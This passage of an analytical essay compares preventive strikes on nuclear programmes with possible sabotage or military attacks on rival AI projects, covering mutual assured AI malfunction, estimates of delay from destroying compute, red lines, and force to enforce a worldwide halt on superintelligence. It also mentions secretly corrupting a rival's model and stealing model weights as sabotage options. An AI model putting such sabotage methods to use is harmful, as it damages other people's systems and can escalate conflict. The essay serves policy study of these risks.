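The best-known attack on a nuclear programme is Israel's destruction of the Osirak reactor in June 1981. In a 2004 policy brief, *The Osiraq Myth*, the political scientist Dan Reiter challenged the common claim that the attack ended Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions.

Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, uses newer Iraqi sources and finds that the attack had mixed effects. Iraq had no covert nuclear weapons programme before the attack and started one because of it, but had to take a slower and more difficult technical route. The programme was grossly inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make a weapon. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped it.

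*Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, a commentary in The National Interest, interprets her findings as showing that the attack was counterproductive. That conclusion is somewhat stronger than "mixed", and it depends on what Iraq would have done with Osirak if Israel had left it alone. Iraq might later have used the reactor to build a weapon more quickly. But the attack didn't end the danger, and the programme it provoked was harder for outsiders to see.

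Israel's attack on Syria in September 2007 is a better example of success. Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor at al-Kibar that North Korea had helped to build, and Syria did not retaliate. Israel didn't officially admit the attack until 2018, which made it easier for Syria's president to pretend that little had happened. A newspaper column, *Israel’s preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear* (2025), describes the attack as delaying Syria's nuclear ambitions rather than ending them. No public evidence shows that Syria built another reactor, but its civil war began less than four years after the attack, so we can't tell how long the attack would have kept a stable Syria from trying again.

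In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that did not exist. Iraq had abandoned its nuclear programme after 1991. British and American inquiries in 2004 found the intelligence behind the war unreliable, according to The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks*. Dale (2003), in *U.S. National Security Policies in the Cold War*, judged that President Bush's approach to preventive war was completely different from Truman's. Iraq was also much weaker than the Soviet Union.

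The 1981 attack may have contributed to the mistake of 2003. After the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's hidden programme had been far more advanced than foreign governments had thought. Intelligence agencies had missed a real programme once, so they were less willing to take a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq had no weapons. If so, the attack made a later war more likely by driving the programme underground, even though Iraq had given the programme up by then.

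In a later article on Iran, Braut-Hegghammer asked what governments should do with the time gained by an attack. She saw three options: more strikes, containment or regime change. The United States tried all three on Iraq between 1991 and 2003. The air strikes had little effect, containment crumbled, and regime change was disastrous.

### Iran since June 2025

Messmer (2024), in *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran’s nuclear programme*, used Osirak as a warning against attacking Iran's nuclear facilities. Israel began bombing them on 13 June 2025, and the United States soon joined in. Both said Iran was getting too close to being able to make a weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme. But Iran was enriching uranium to 60% purity, a short step from the roughly 90% needed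 for a weapon, and no other country had enriched uranium to that level without building a bomb.

According to The Korea Times' *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (2026), the twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating. By October 2026, not even Israel claimed that Iran was enriching uranium.

The attacks also left outsiders knowing much less about Iran's nuclear program. Until June 2025 inspectors could visit Iran's declared sites, and the IAEA could estimate that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Since then Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites or told the agency how much of the uranium survived. In March 2026 the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, said that a little over 200 kilograms probably remained in tunnels at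 Isfahan, and some at Natanz. Iran announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the attacks and, as The New Arab reports, cancelled an inspection of it once the bombing began. The agency doesn't know whether the plant contains any nuclear material. In June 2026 ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) reported that the agency still could not do its job in Iran.

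The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, about eight months after their first campaign, and this war lasted longer than the twelve days of the first. The New Arab puts the death toll at 8,000 or more. In early October 2026, Vice President Vance was still demanding a "meaningful" cut in Iran's enrichment capacity as a condition of peace.

It is too early to say whether the attacks have prevented an Iranian bomb, but they have clearly made it harder to know whether Iran is building one. Without inspections, the attacker is also less likely to get a timely warning, so it has more reason to attack again on suspicion.

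### What predicts an attack

Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Some of these attacks came during wars that had started for other reasons. Iran bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in September 1980, early in the Iran-Iraq War and months before Israel did. Iraq later bombed an unfinished Iranian reactor at Bushehr.

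*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) is the main statistical study. Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They found that both were more likely when the two states had previously been in violent conflict, when the state with the programme had a highly autocratic government, and when the two states had very different foreign policy interests. They concluded that states attack when they feel highly threatened by the prospect of a particular country getting the bomb.

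The estimated effect of earlier violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain, with a 95% range of about 0.9 to 4.8. Fox and colleagues got the same result in 2020 when they re-ran Fuhrmann and Kreps's code on the original data. This confirms the calculation, but it doesn't test whether Fuhrmann and Kreps classified the cases correctly or whether the pattern has held since 2000.

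More surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not deter states from attacking. This seems to conflict with the American decisions not to attack the Soviet Union and China, in which retaliation was a major worry. One explanation is that they studied only targets without nuclear weapons, most of which could do limited damage to the attacker. We therefore can't infer much from their finding about whether a state would attack a rival that could destroy its cities. The finding suggests that leaders who feel threatened enough will attack even when they expect substantial retaliation or condemnation, and the attacks on Iran since 2025 seem to fit this pattern.

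If the same predictors applied to AI, the United States would be more likely to consider attacking China's projects than the reverse, because China is more autocratic. Yet many strategists worry more about China attacking the leading American laboratories. The predictors describe who felt threatened by nuclear programmes, usually in weaker states, and may be of little use for understanding a race between two great powers.

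A policy brief in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes that air strikes may halt a nuclear programme temporarily, but may also drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

All of this evidence has a selection problem, because historians can count attacks fairly reliably but can count decisions not to attack only if they left records. Bundy claimed in 1988 that the discussions about China had been "talk, not serious planning or real intent", and the documents that contradicted him became public only later. Soviet and Chinese leaders may have had similar discussions that we know nothing about. If such cases are missing, leaders who were tempted to attack would seem to have done so more often than they did.

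The three known refusals here are also too few to prove that great powers won't attack each other. If leaders in that position attacked one time in five, three refusals in a row would still happen about half the time.

### How far the comparison carries to AI

The lesson about retaliation probably applies best to AI. Neither the Soviet Union in 1947 nor China in 1964 could have answered an attack with nuclear weapons, but each could threaten American allies or bases, and American leaders did not attack. The United States and China can now destroy each other's cities with nuclear weapons, so a leader considering an attack on the other country's AI project would face a much greater danger. A country without nuclear weapons or a strong ally has less protection, as the attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran showed.

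Nuclear weapons made China harder to attack but didn't let it rule its neighbours, so its rivals could tolerate them. If Fearon is right that AI will not overturn the nuclear balance, losing the AI race may be just as tolerable. But if AI did bring a decisive strategic advantage, Robert Johnson's argument that China's nuclear weapons would hardly change the balance of power would not carry over, and waiting would be much more dangerous than it was in 1964.

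A delay could also be worth more in an AI race, because it could change who wins. Suppose an attack would harm the attacker as much as eight more years of its advantage would benefit it. A five-year delay wouldn't justify the attack unless the attacker could do something useful with the time. The United States already had the bomb in 1964, so delaying China would only have prolonged an American advantage. In an AI race, a state that is six months behind and sets its rival back by two years gains a lead of eighteen months, which may be enough if it thinks the first to reach superintelligence will win everything. A trailing state could therefore find a short delay worth fighting for. How long a delay it could get is uncertain, because AI is a commercial technology with hardware and expertise spread across many places, whereas nuclear programmes depend on a few distinctive plants.

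## War to stop a rival's AI project

A state that expects to lose the AI race could try to wreck the leading project before it finishes. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, argues that every bid for AI dominance already risks sabotage, and that governments could use this risk to deter one another. The paper calls this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear standoff of mutual assured destruction.

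### The argument for MAIM

The argument has four steps.

1. A rival's attempt to build superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether it succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, the rival may dominate everyone else. If the rival loses control of its AI, everyone may die.
2. AI projects are easy to sabotage.
3. States will therefore sabotage any project that frightens them enough.
4. Because governments expect this, they will not make a bid for dominance in the first place.

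The first step gives a state two separate reasons to attack. It might distrust American intentions, and even if it trusted them completely, it might still fear that an American company would lose control of its AI. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, says that even a country's allies would share this second fear.

The second step depends on how companies build AI today. The best systems need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so big and hot that they are hard to put safely underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most laboratories have lax security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

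The original paper describes an escalation ladder that starts with spying and covert sabotage, moves to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres, and ends with attacks on targets unrelated to AI. A state that starts at the bottom can show its rival that it is serious while giving the rival time to back down.

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state attacks first, when its rival has done nothing except build AI. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption, although strictly it is prevention, and they think it frees MAIM from some of the requirements of nuclear deterrence. The attacker doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike, and it doesn't need to admit responsibility, because the damage to the project is the same even if nobody knows who caused it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's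 nuclear programme. That comparison now looks weaker, since the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again within months and inspectors still can't account for the uranium.

Oscar Delaney, writing for IAPS, separates two easily confused claims made by Hendrycks and his co-authors. The descriptive claim is that threats and acts of sabotage will slow AI down, and the normative claim is that we should want them to. Someone could believe that China will attack American data centres and still think the attack would be a catastrophe.

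Delaney estimates the probability that the descriptive claim is true, taking the United States as the leader and China as the attacker. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will take action that delays American AI by at least six months, and if it does, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. His estimate for the claim is the product of these, about 25%.

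The same numbers imply a chance of about 17% that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. This isn't the probability of a war, because the result could be years of mutual sabotage rather than nuclear war. But it is two thirds as likely as the outcome in which MAIM works, which is uncomfortably high. All of these figures are one person's judgement.

### Would losing look that bad?

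China has little reason to attack if it expects to stay close behind the United States. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* puts it about six months behind. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a gap of months could still become enormous through what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build the next AI systems. The first country to achieve this might be far ahead before its rival could copy it. Whether that would happen depends on how fast an intelligence explosion would be, a long-running dispute that the present size of the gap does not settle.

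China could also steal the American system. A trained model is stored as files of numbers called weights, and Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably steal those files today. A commenter on their essay who defended MAIM argued that theft is a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. A state that hopes to be a fast follower would surely prefer theft to other kinds of sabotage. But theft would help less if China lacked the compute to make full use of the stolen model. Theft also would not reduce the danger of losing control, since two countries would then be running a system that neither might be able to control.

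Chinese leaders would also have to believe that superintelligence was coming. IAPS notes that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models can lead to it. If the doubters are wrong, China may notice too late. Delaney's estimate is still 70% because he expects China's understanding to improve as AI does. That estimate seems rather high, given that the Chinese government has shown so few public signs of worrying about American superintelligence.

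Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies don't have to wait for their leaders to be convinced, because spying on a rival's technology and preparing to disrupt it is already their job. This is a good reason to expect both countries to have plans on file. But a leader would have to approve anything that might start a war, and having plans doesn't make that decision easier.

### What would trigger an attack

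In a nuclear standoff, everybody knows what triggers retaliation. There is no such moment in AI development, and most critics of MAIM start from this problem. David Abecassis gives it the most systematic treatment in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has warned about superintelligence for many years, though MIRI published the essay as his own opinion and not the institute's. He lists seven conditions for successful deterrence:

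- The rival cannot get what it wants without crossing the red line.
- The state making the threat can tell when the rival crosses the line.
- It can explain clearly where the line is.
- The rival believes that it is able to carry out the threat.
- The rival believes that it is willing to.
- The threatened harm outweighs what the rival hopes to gain.
- The rival's leaders respond to costs and benefits, even if imperfectly.

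Hendrycks and his co-authors would draw the line at an intelligence recursion. Abecassis thinks this is about as late as anyone could draw it. Companies already want AI that can write software without supervision, and such a system may be only a short step from one that can design its own successor. Progress towards that point is also gradual, so a government could let its companies advance in steps that are each too small to fight over, a tactic strategists call salami slicing.

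Moving the line back to some earlier ability is hard. Foreign spies would have to judge from a distance what even the developers can't reliably predict, such as how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. A model that is better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, even if no one intended it, and it may improve further after training when people give it better tools.

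Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to react. They also say a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Delaney makes a similar point about Russia, which doesn't know exactly what one of its drones would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but would probably be bolder if it knew that none ever would.

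Both examples show that a vague threat can deter. But everyone can see a blackout or a drone over Poland, whereas a recursion would happen inside a company's computers, so rivals might be unsure whether it had happened. That uncertainty is worse than uncertainty about how they would respond.

Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* says that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see, and it won't be able to see it until the threat has worked. The state might instead have to threaten other targets, perhaps ones unconnected with dangerous AI, until its rival let the inspectors in. He says this looks like blackmail and has no precedent. AI Frontiers adds that the AI-assisted inspection tools the paper proposes don't exist yet, and that at least a dozen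 American laboratories are working on the most advanced models.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute that the most advanced AI requires. Outsiders can see factories and very large data centres. But the rule would also forbid a great deal of useful work, and governments would have to give up benefits now to prevent something that may be years away. It would turn MAIM into something close to a general halt to advanced AI.

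### What sabotage can destroy

An AI project needs chips, electricity, trained models, code and people who know how to use them. An attacker can destroy the chips, but developers can keep copies of their models and code in many places, and an attack on a data centre leaves published research and most of the researchers' knowledge intact.

Subtler sabotage has limits as well. Developers monitor a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference, and they could restore an earlier copy of the model. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. AI hardware is also more varied than the equipment in a single enrichment plant, and different companies run it.

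IAPS suggests a kind of sabotage that might work better. China could corrupt an American model in some hidden way, or merely claim to have done so. American commanders might then refuse to trust the model with anything important, which would take away much of its military value. A false claim is easy to make, but that also gives the commanders less reason to believe it.

The delay from physical destruction is easier to estimate. Suppose that a country's compute grows 2.5 times a year, which is about as fast as Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found the leading AI supercomputers growing. An attack destroys a share f of that compute. Afterwards the country rebuilds at its old rate of growth, starting from what survived. It then reaches every later level of compute behind schedule, by this number of years:

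ln(1 / (1 − f)) / ln(2.5)

Losing half its compute delays a country by 0.76 years, or about nine months, and losing 90% delays it by 2.5 years. An attacker would have to destroy about 37% of the country's compute to cause a six-month delay, the shortest that Delaney counts as effective. If compute now grows fourfold each year, losing half causes a delay of six months and losing 90% causes a delay of about 20 months.

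These figures assume that there is only one attack, that AI progress depends only on compute, and that a country with half as much compute can add only half as much the following year. Other assumptions change the results a great deal.

| What happens after the attack | Delay if half is lost | Delay if 90% is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 2.5 times a year from what survived | 9 months | 2.5 years |
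| No new chips arrive for two years, then growth resumes from what survived | 2.8 years | 4.5 years |
| Compute grows from what survived, and better software makes it go three times as far each year | 4 months | 14 months |
| The leading project had a quarter of the country's compute, and the government now gives it everything that survived | None | 1 year |
| Chips keep arriving as planned, and the project needs ten times the country's present compute | 3 weeks | 5 weeks |

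The delay in the last row is short because an attack on data centres leaves standing the factories that make new chips. If the country's present compute is 1, it would reach 10 in about two and a half years without an attack. If the country loses 0.9 today and its suppliers deliver everything they had planned, it will have 9.1 by then and reach 10 about five weeks later. In a fast-growing industry, most of the compute that matters hasn't been built yet. But if the project already had all the compute it needed, losing 90% would delay it by about eight months, even with deliveries on schedule.

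The fourth row also weakens the case for attacking. American companies spread their compute over many products and compete with one another. A government at war could take the remaining compute and give it all to the best laboratory. If the country had lost only half its compute, that laboratory would end up with twice as much as before. The government could have done this in peacetime, but an attack would make it far easier to justify.

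The third row probably favours the defender too much, since researchers need compute to test new software and would make slower progress without it. An attacker could lengthen the delay by destroying whatever the country rebuilt, or by frightening away investors and skilled staff. A defender could shorten it by spreading chips over more sites in advance or by using data centres in allied countries. In all of these calculations, the halt is permanent only if the attacks continue indefinitely, which would mean an ongoing war between the two countries.

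A runner-up also has to consider retaliation. Suppose it is six months behind and its attack sets the leader back nine months, which puts the runner-up three months ahead. If the leader responds by destroying the same share of the runner-up's compute, both countries lose nine months and the leader is six months ahead again. The war has then delayed both projects without narrowing the gap. That is a poor result for a government that wanted to win, but it may be enough for one whose main fear is that somebody will lose control of AI.

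### The incentive to strike early

Destroying chip factories does the most damage while the rival still lacks most of the compute it will need. Once the rival has installed enough, losing the factories hardly matters, and the attacker has to strike data centres in the rival's own territory. But an early attack is also the hardest to justify, because there is little evidence yet that the project is dangerous, and a leader who waits for proof may miss the time when an attack would be most useful.

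The escalation ladder makes this worse in one respect. Escalating slowly lets both sides negotiate, but it also gives the defender time to improve its security and disperse its hardware. There is time for slow escalation if an intelligence recursion takes years, but if it takes weeks, a state that starts with a minor cyberattack may not have time to try anything else. A government that expects a fast recursion therefore has reason to skip the milder steps, which are what make MAIM look safer than ordinary preventive war.

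Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information and sudden breakthroughs could push states into attacking too soon, but they say these dangers come from racing to superintelligence and that critics wrongly blame them on MAIM. This is largely fair, since China would have the same reasons to fear an American project if nobody had proposed MAIM. However, it defends only the descriptive claim. The normative claim also requires that urging governments to prepare for sabotage makes the situation safer than it would otherwise be, and preparations for sabotage can look very much like preparations for an attack.

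### Would the threat deter anyone?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND question why a state would give in to a threat to attack its AI programme. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, they argue that the state would lose the programme if it gave in, and would also lose it if it ignored the threat and was attacked.

The threat of sabotage deters a state only if the chance of success is at least G / (G + L), the threshold given earlier for secret projects. G is again the gain from finishing, but L now counts only what the state loses in an attack beyond what it would have given up by halting voluntarily. If L is a tenth of G, sabotage must have at least a 91% chance of success to deter. If L is zero, success must be certain. The arithmetic of delay suggests that sabotage would usually slow a determined state without stopping it.

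Abecassis has seen something similar in tabletop exercises, in which people play the two governments. The players often sabotage each other's AI projects, and development usually continues more slowly. He has not yet seen a game in which sabotage, including physical strikes, stopped development. He admits that this is a limited sample, and players lose nothing by continuing.

He concludes that MAIM would have to rely on punishment as well as sabotage. A state would have to threaten things its rival valued more than the AI project, and this raises the risk of a wider war.

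The RAND objection leaves out the difference between halting under an agreement and being attacked. A state that halts under an agreement keeps its data centres for other uses and sees its rival halt too, whereas a state that is attacked loses them while its rival may carry on. This difference could be large, which would make L large. So the threat works much better if there is a deal to accept. China would probably have to offer to limit its own AI, and Delaney expects that a China frightened enough to attack would be willing to. If China attacked American projects while speeding up its own, the United States would see the attack as a bid for dominance.

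Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. The rival would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. It might also choose safer methods if others threatened only the most dangerous ones. If it carried on regardless, everyone would learn how aggressive it was. They present MAIM as a way to gain some years until governments can reach an agreement that inspectors can verify, which is a more modest and more believable claim than that MAIM would keep the peace through deterrence.

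### Escalation between nuclear powers

The United States could also try to deter the sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of American nuclear policy, left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader might decide that risking American domination was less dangerous than risking nuclear war. Washington could make that decision more likely by promising massive retaliation in advance, protecting its data centres and hiding its projects' progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but they aren't sure it is riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

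An attacker may also misjudge how its target will interpret an attack. Companies and armed forces use the same data centres for many purposes, so an attack meant only to slow research might look like the start of a general war. Cyberattacks are less likely to have this effect, since states already carry them out against each other routinely. A missile strike on a data centre in Texas would be far more shocking, because no nuclear power has ever fired missiles at the American mainland.

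Delaney thinks the United States would probably back down, mainly because Americans care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. But backing down could look weak, and hawks might win the argument. China has also issued many "final warnings" and then done little, so Washington might dismiss a real one as a bluff.

The two sides would disagree about who started the war. Rehman and his colleagues call threats to sabotage a rival's AI "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the unilateral and coercive act is the pursuit of total dominance, which could count as an act of war and so make sabotage self-defence. General Anderson used much the same reasoning early in the Cold War. The argument is more persuasive when the rival has announced that it wants to rule the world than when it has only built a very large computer. Usually a government would see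 only the computer and have to guess the rival's intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials come to understand superintelligence. Mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, as they point out, but it took the atomic bomb to change people's minds.

Whether MAIM is desirable depends on what would happen without it. Delaney compares three outcomes: a war over AI that goes nuclear, a long joint slowdown, and an uninterrupted American race to superintelligence. Someone who thinks an uninterrupted race would almost certainly end in disaster should accept a fair amount of risk to prevent it, while someone who thinks researchers will probably make superintelligence safe in time should accept very little.

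### Who would attack?

Most writers in this debate treat China as the attacker because it is the runner-up. China has the strongest forces of any country trailing the United States in AI, and a short delay to American projects could put it ahead. It also has more to lose than any other challenger, since it trades heavily with the United States and buys American chips when the US government allows it. Because it is close behind, it can also hope to catch up by stealing or copying. Russia has much less hope of catching up, which may make it more dangerous than China. Delaney suggests that Russia has more reason than China to attack AI projects because it can't compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think such a country might prefer open preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

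But if a third power attacks only the leader, the runner-up may take the lead. Suppose the United States is three months ahead of China, and Russia sets the American project back by nine months. China is now six months ahead, so Russia has only changed which country is likely to dominate the world. To avoid this, Russia would have to attack both countries. Otherwise, it would have to prefer one of them and accept the consequences. Russia's nuclear arsenal also gives it less to fear from either country, if Fearon is right about what AI can do to nuclear deterrence.

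A third power might instead attack covertly and let others take the blame. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that sabotage can slow a project even if nobody knows who did it, but the victim still has to decide whom to punish. If Russia secretly disabled American data centres during a crisis over Taiwan, Washington would very likely suspect China first. Cold War strategists used the term "catalytic war" for a war that a third country provokes in this way, and anonymous sabotage seems well suited to causing one.

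Middle powers such as Japan, Germany or Brazil have as much reason as Russia to fear both leaders, but far less ability to attack them. Even together, they could not bomb American or Chinese data centres without risking devastating retaliation. They could apply pressure peacefully, because the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply equipment and components that chipmakers would struggle to replace. Refusing to export these would not be an act of war, though a superpower that believed it was months from superintelligence might treat it as one. Most of the countries that could do this also depend on the United States for their defence, so they would probably act only if they feared losing control of AI more than losing American protection.

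The United States could also be the attacker, if China unexpectedly took the lead. *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), by former White House official Jacob Stokes, examines this case for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank with close ties to government. Stokes recommends that officials use a simulated crisis to work out when and how Washington might act against a Chinese AGI project, and that they prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes his view that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, while missiles and bombs would be the last resort and the most likely to escalate. The headline goes further than Stokes does, since CNAS's summary recommends diplomacy with China alongside planning, and he doubts that whoever builds AGI first will automatically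 dominate the world. If he is right, the case for bombing any country's AGI project is much weaker.

*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a September commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, compared talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism and pointed out that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. It paid little attention to Stokes's caveats, but stressed his White House career and warned that his ideas could become official policy. The article is propaganda, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately think. But it does show how easily one country can treat the other's contingency planning as proof of hostile intent, even when the planner holds no government office.

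According to TechRadar, Iranian missiles have already hit data centres belonging to Amazon's cloud computing business and knocked some American military systems offline. The article mentions this only in passing and does not describe the damage, so it is little help in judging how much such an attack achieves. Iran was already at war and attacked the data centres because they were useful to its enemy, not to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

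## War to enforce a worldwide halt on superintelligence

A government might attack a foreign AI project without wanting the technology for itself. It would have to believe that whoever builds superintelligence will lose control of it, and that there is therefore no advantage in building it first. Stopping one rival would not be enough, because any other country might continue the work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the best-known argument for using force to enforce a worldwide halt in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), an article for TIME magazine. An open letter had just called for a six-month pause, but Yudkowsky thought making superintelligence safe could easily take thirty years. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would track every advanced chip sold. If a country outside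 the agreement built a large cluster of chips, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and the nuclear powers among them should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange.

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Eliezer Yudkowsky was asking people to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his policy might cause. He does rank the dangers that way, but he was proposing conventional strikes, not nuclear ones. He meant that the allies enforcing the halt should be willing to strike even if the target might retaliate with nuclear weapons.

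### What countries would give up

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, set out the full argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They say developers train AI systems rather than design them, can't reliably choose what goals the systems end up with, and might not survive their first mistake with a superintelligence. The book suggests that nobody should be allowed to own more than about eight of the best 2024 chips without international monitoring.

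MIRI's researchers then drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a global moratorium, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, but the MIRI draft goes into much more detail about who may do what. It limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training and measures hardware in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip.

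| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Free |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Holding chips equal to more than 16 H100s in one cluster | Only in declared facilities, under monitoring |

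The draft would set a low limit on training computation. DeepSeek's R1 used about four times that amount, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models. The chip rule would hardly affect hobbyists, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000.

Members would have 120 days to move their larger clusters into declared facilities. Inspectors could then watch the facilities with cameras, measure their power use, and rerun a sample of the operators' declared work. The United States and China would form the council that runs the agreement, each with a veto. The council would also approve surprise inspections, so each country may be able to block an inspection of itself, although according to the draft, both would keep spying on each other.

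The draft also bans research into better training methods, though it concedes that banning research is normally a bad idea. It cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. By its figures, 16 H100 chips would need about two years to reach the banned level of training. After three more years at that rate, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 27 days, and monitoring large data centres would no longer be enough. Verifying the research ban would mean interviewing scientists and protecting whistleblowers, which is more feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the research.

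Hidden chips are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and expect anything under 100 to be quite difficult. But by the same arithmetic, 1,000 H100s would reach the banned level in about 12 days, and 100 would reach it in about four months. A model of that size would probably be harmless today, since they chose a limit below the level they consider dangerous. Training it would still be a violation, and the draft presumes that any unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Members therefore wouldn't have to prove intent, but a careless company would be guilty of the same thing as a government trying to build superintelligence.

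### When the members would use force

Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused, the next country might need a couple of years. A halt that lasts decades therefore has to cover every country, and the country most likely to be bombed under this plan is a third country that refused to join.

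Under the draft agreement, members first try to stop a project through export controls, diplomacy and sanctions. If those fail, they may disrupt it by other means, after a dispute process meant to prevent unnecessary attacks. They also promise not to impede one another's reasonable measures against projects in non-member countries. Force could also be used against a member, and the agreement gathers chips into declared sites partly so that the other members could disable them if a member persistently broke the rules.

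How soon the members would need force depends on what they do with existing chips. The draft lets countries keep them because running today's models is useful. A country that left the agreement could then start a large training run quickly. This makes a sudden attack on it more likely, because the other members would have little time to talk it out of the run. If everyone destroyed their chips and factories instead, Scher and colleagues think a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild.

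Yudkowsky returned to the question of force in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, where he mainly distinguishes force that people can predict and avoid from force that they can't. A taxpayer knows that the state will eventually send armed men if he refuses to pay, and that he can prevent this by paying. A country could likewise avoid an airstrike under a published ban by not building the data centre. A man with a truck bomb gives nobody that choice, and he would also achieve nothing, because other companies would buy the chips that his victim could no longer use.

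The second half of this argument also rules out many government actions. If destroying one company's data centre only shifts its work to other companies, then a state that bombs one foreign project without a worldwide ban in place gains some delay but no safety. Yudkowsky describes his proposed airstrike as protecting a ban that already works, and the case for it is much weaker without one.

His example is North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built a data centre that nobody monitored, he thinks the United States and China should tell it plainly that they are terrified and will destroy the building with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. He doubts that North Korea would retaliate with nuclear weapons, but he would go ahead despite the risk. He wants the warning to be blunt because vague warnings have started wars. On one view, Hitler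 invaded Poland partly because he mistook Britain's diplomatic language for softness.

North Korea is an easy case, since the two strongest powers agree and the target is weak. Soon after the TIME article, Yudkowsky had applied the same reasoning to Russia, which could destroy every country that attacked it. He conceded at the time that treaties normally bind only their members and that threatening an outsider in this way would be extraordinary. The comparison with taxes fails here because Russia, though it might be able to predict and avoid the strike, would never have agreed to the rule and would very likely regard the strike as an ordinary act of war.

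Miles Brundage separates enforcement from attack more sharply. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he treats a war to stop another state's AI as one of the crises that good governance should prevent. He would get countries to comply through common standards, inspections that respect each side's security and sovereignty, and incentives to take part. He thinks this could work because neither the United States nor China wants the other to lose control of its AI. His plan is less useful if a country refuses every incentive, the case that most worries Yudkowsky.

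### Why two states that fear the same thing might fight

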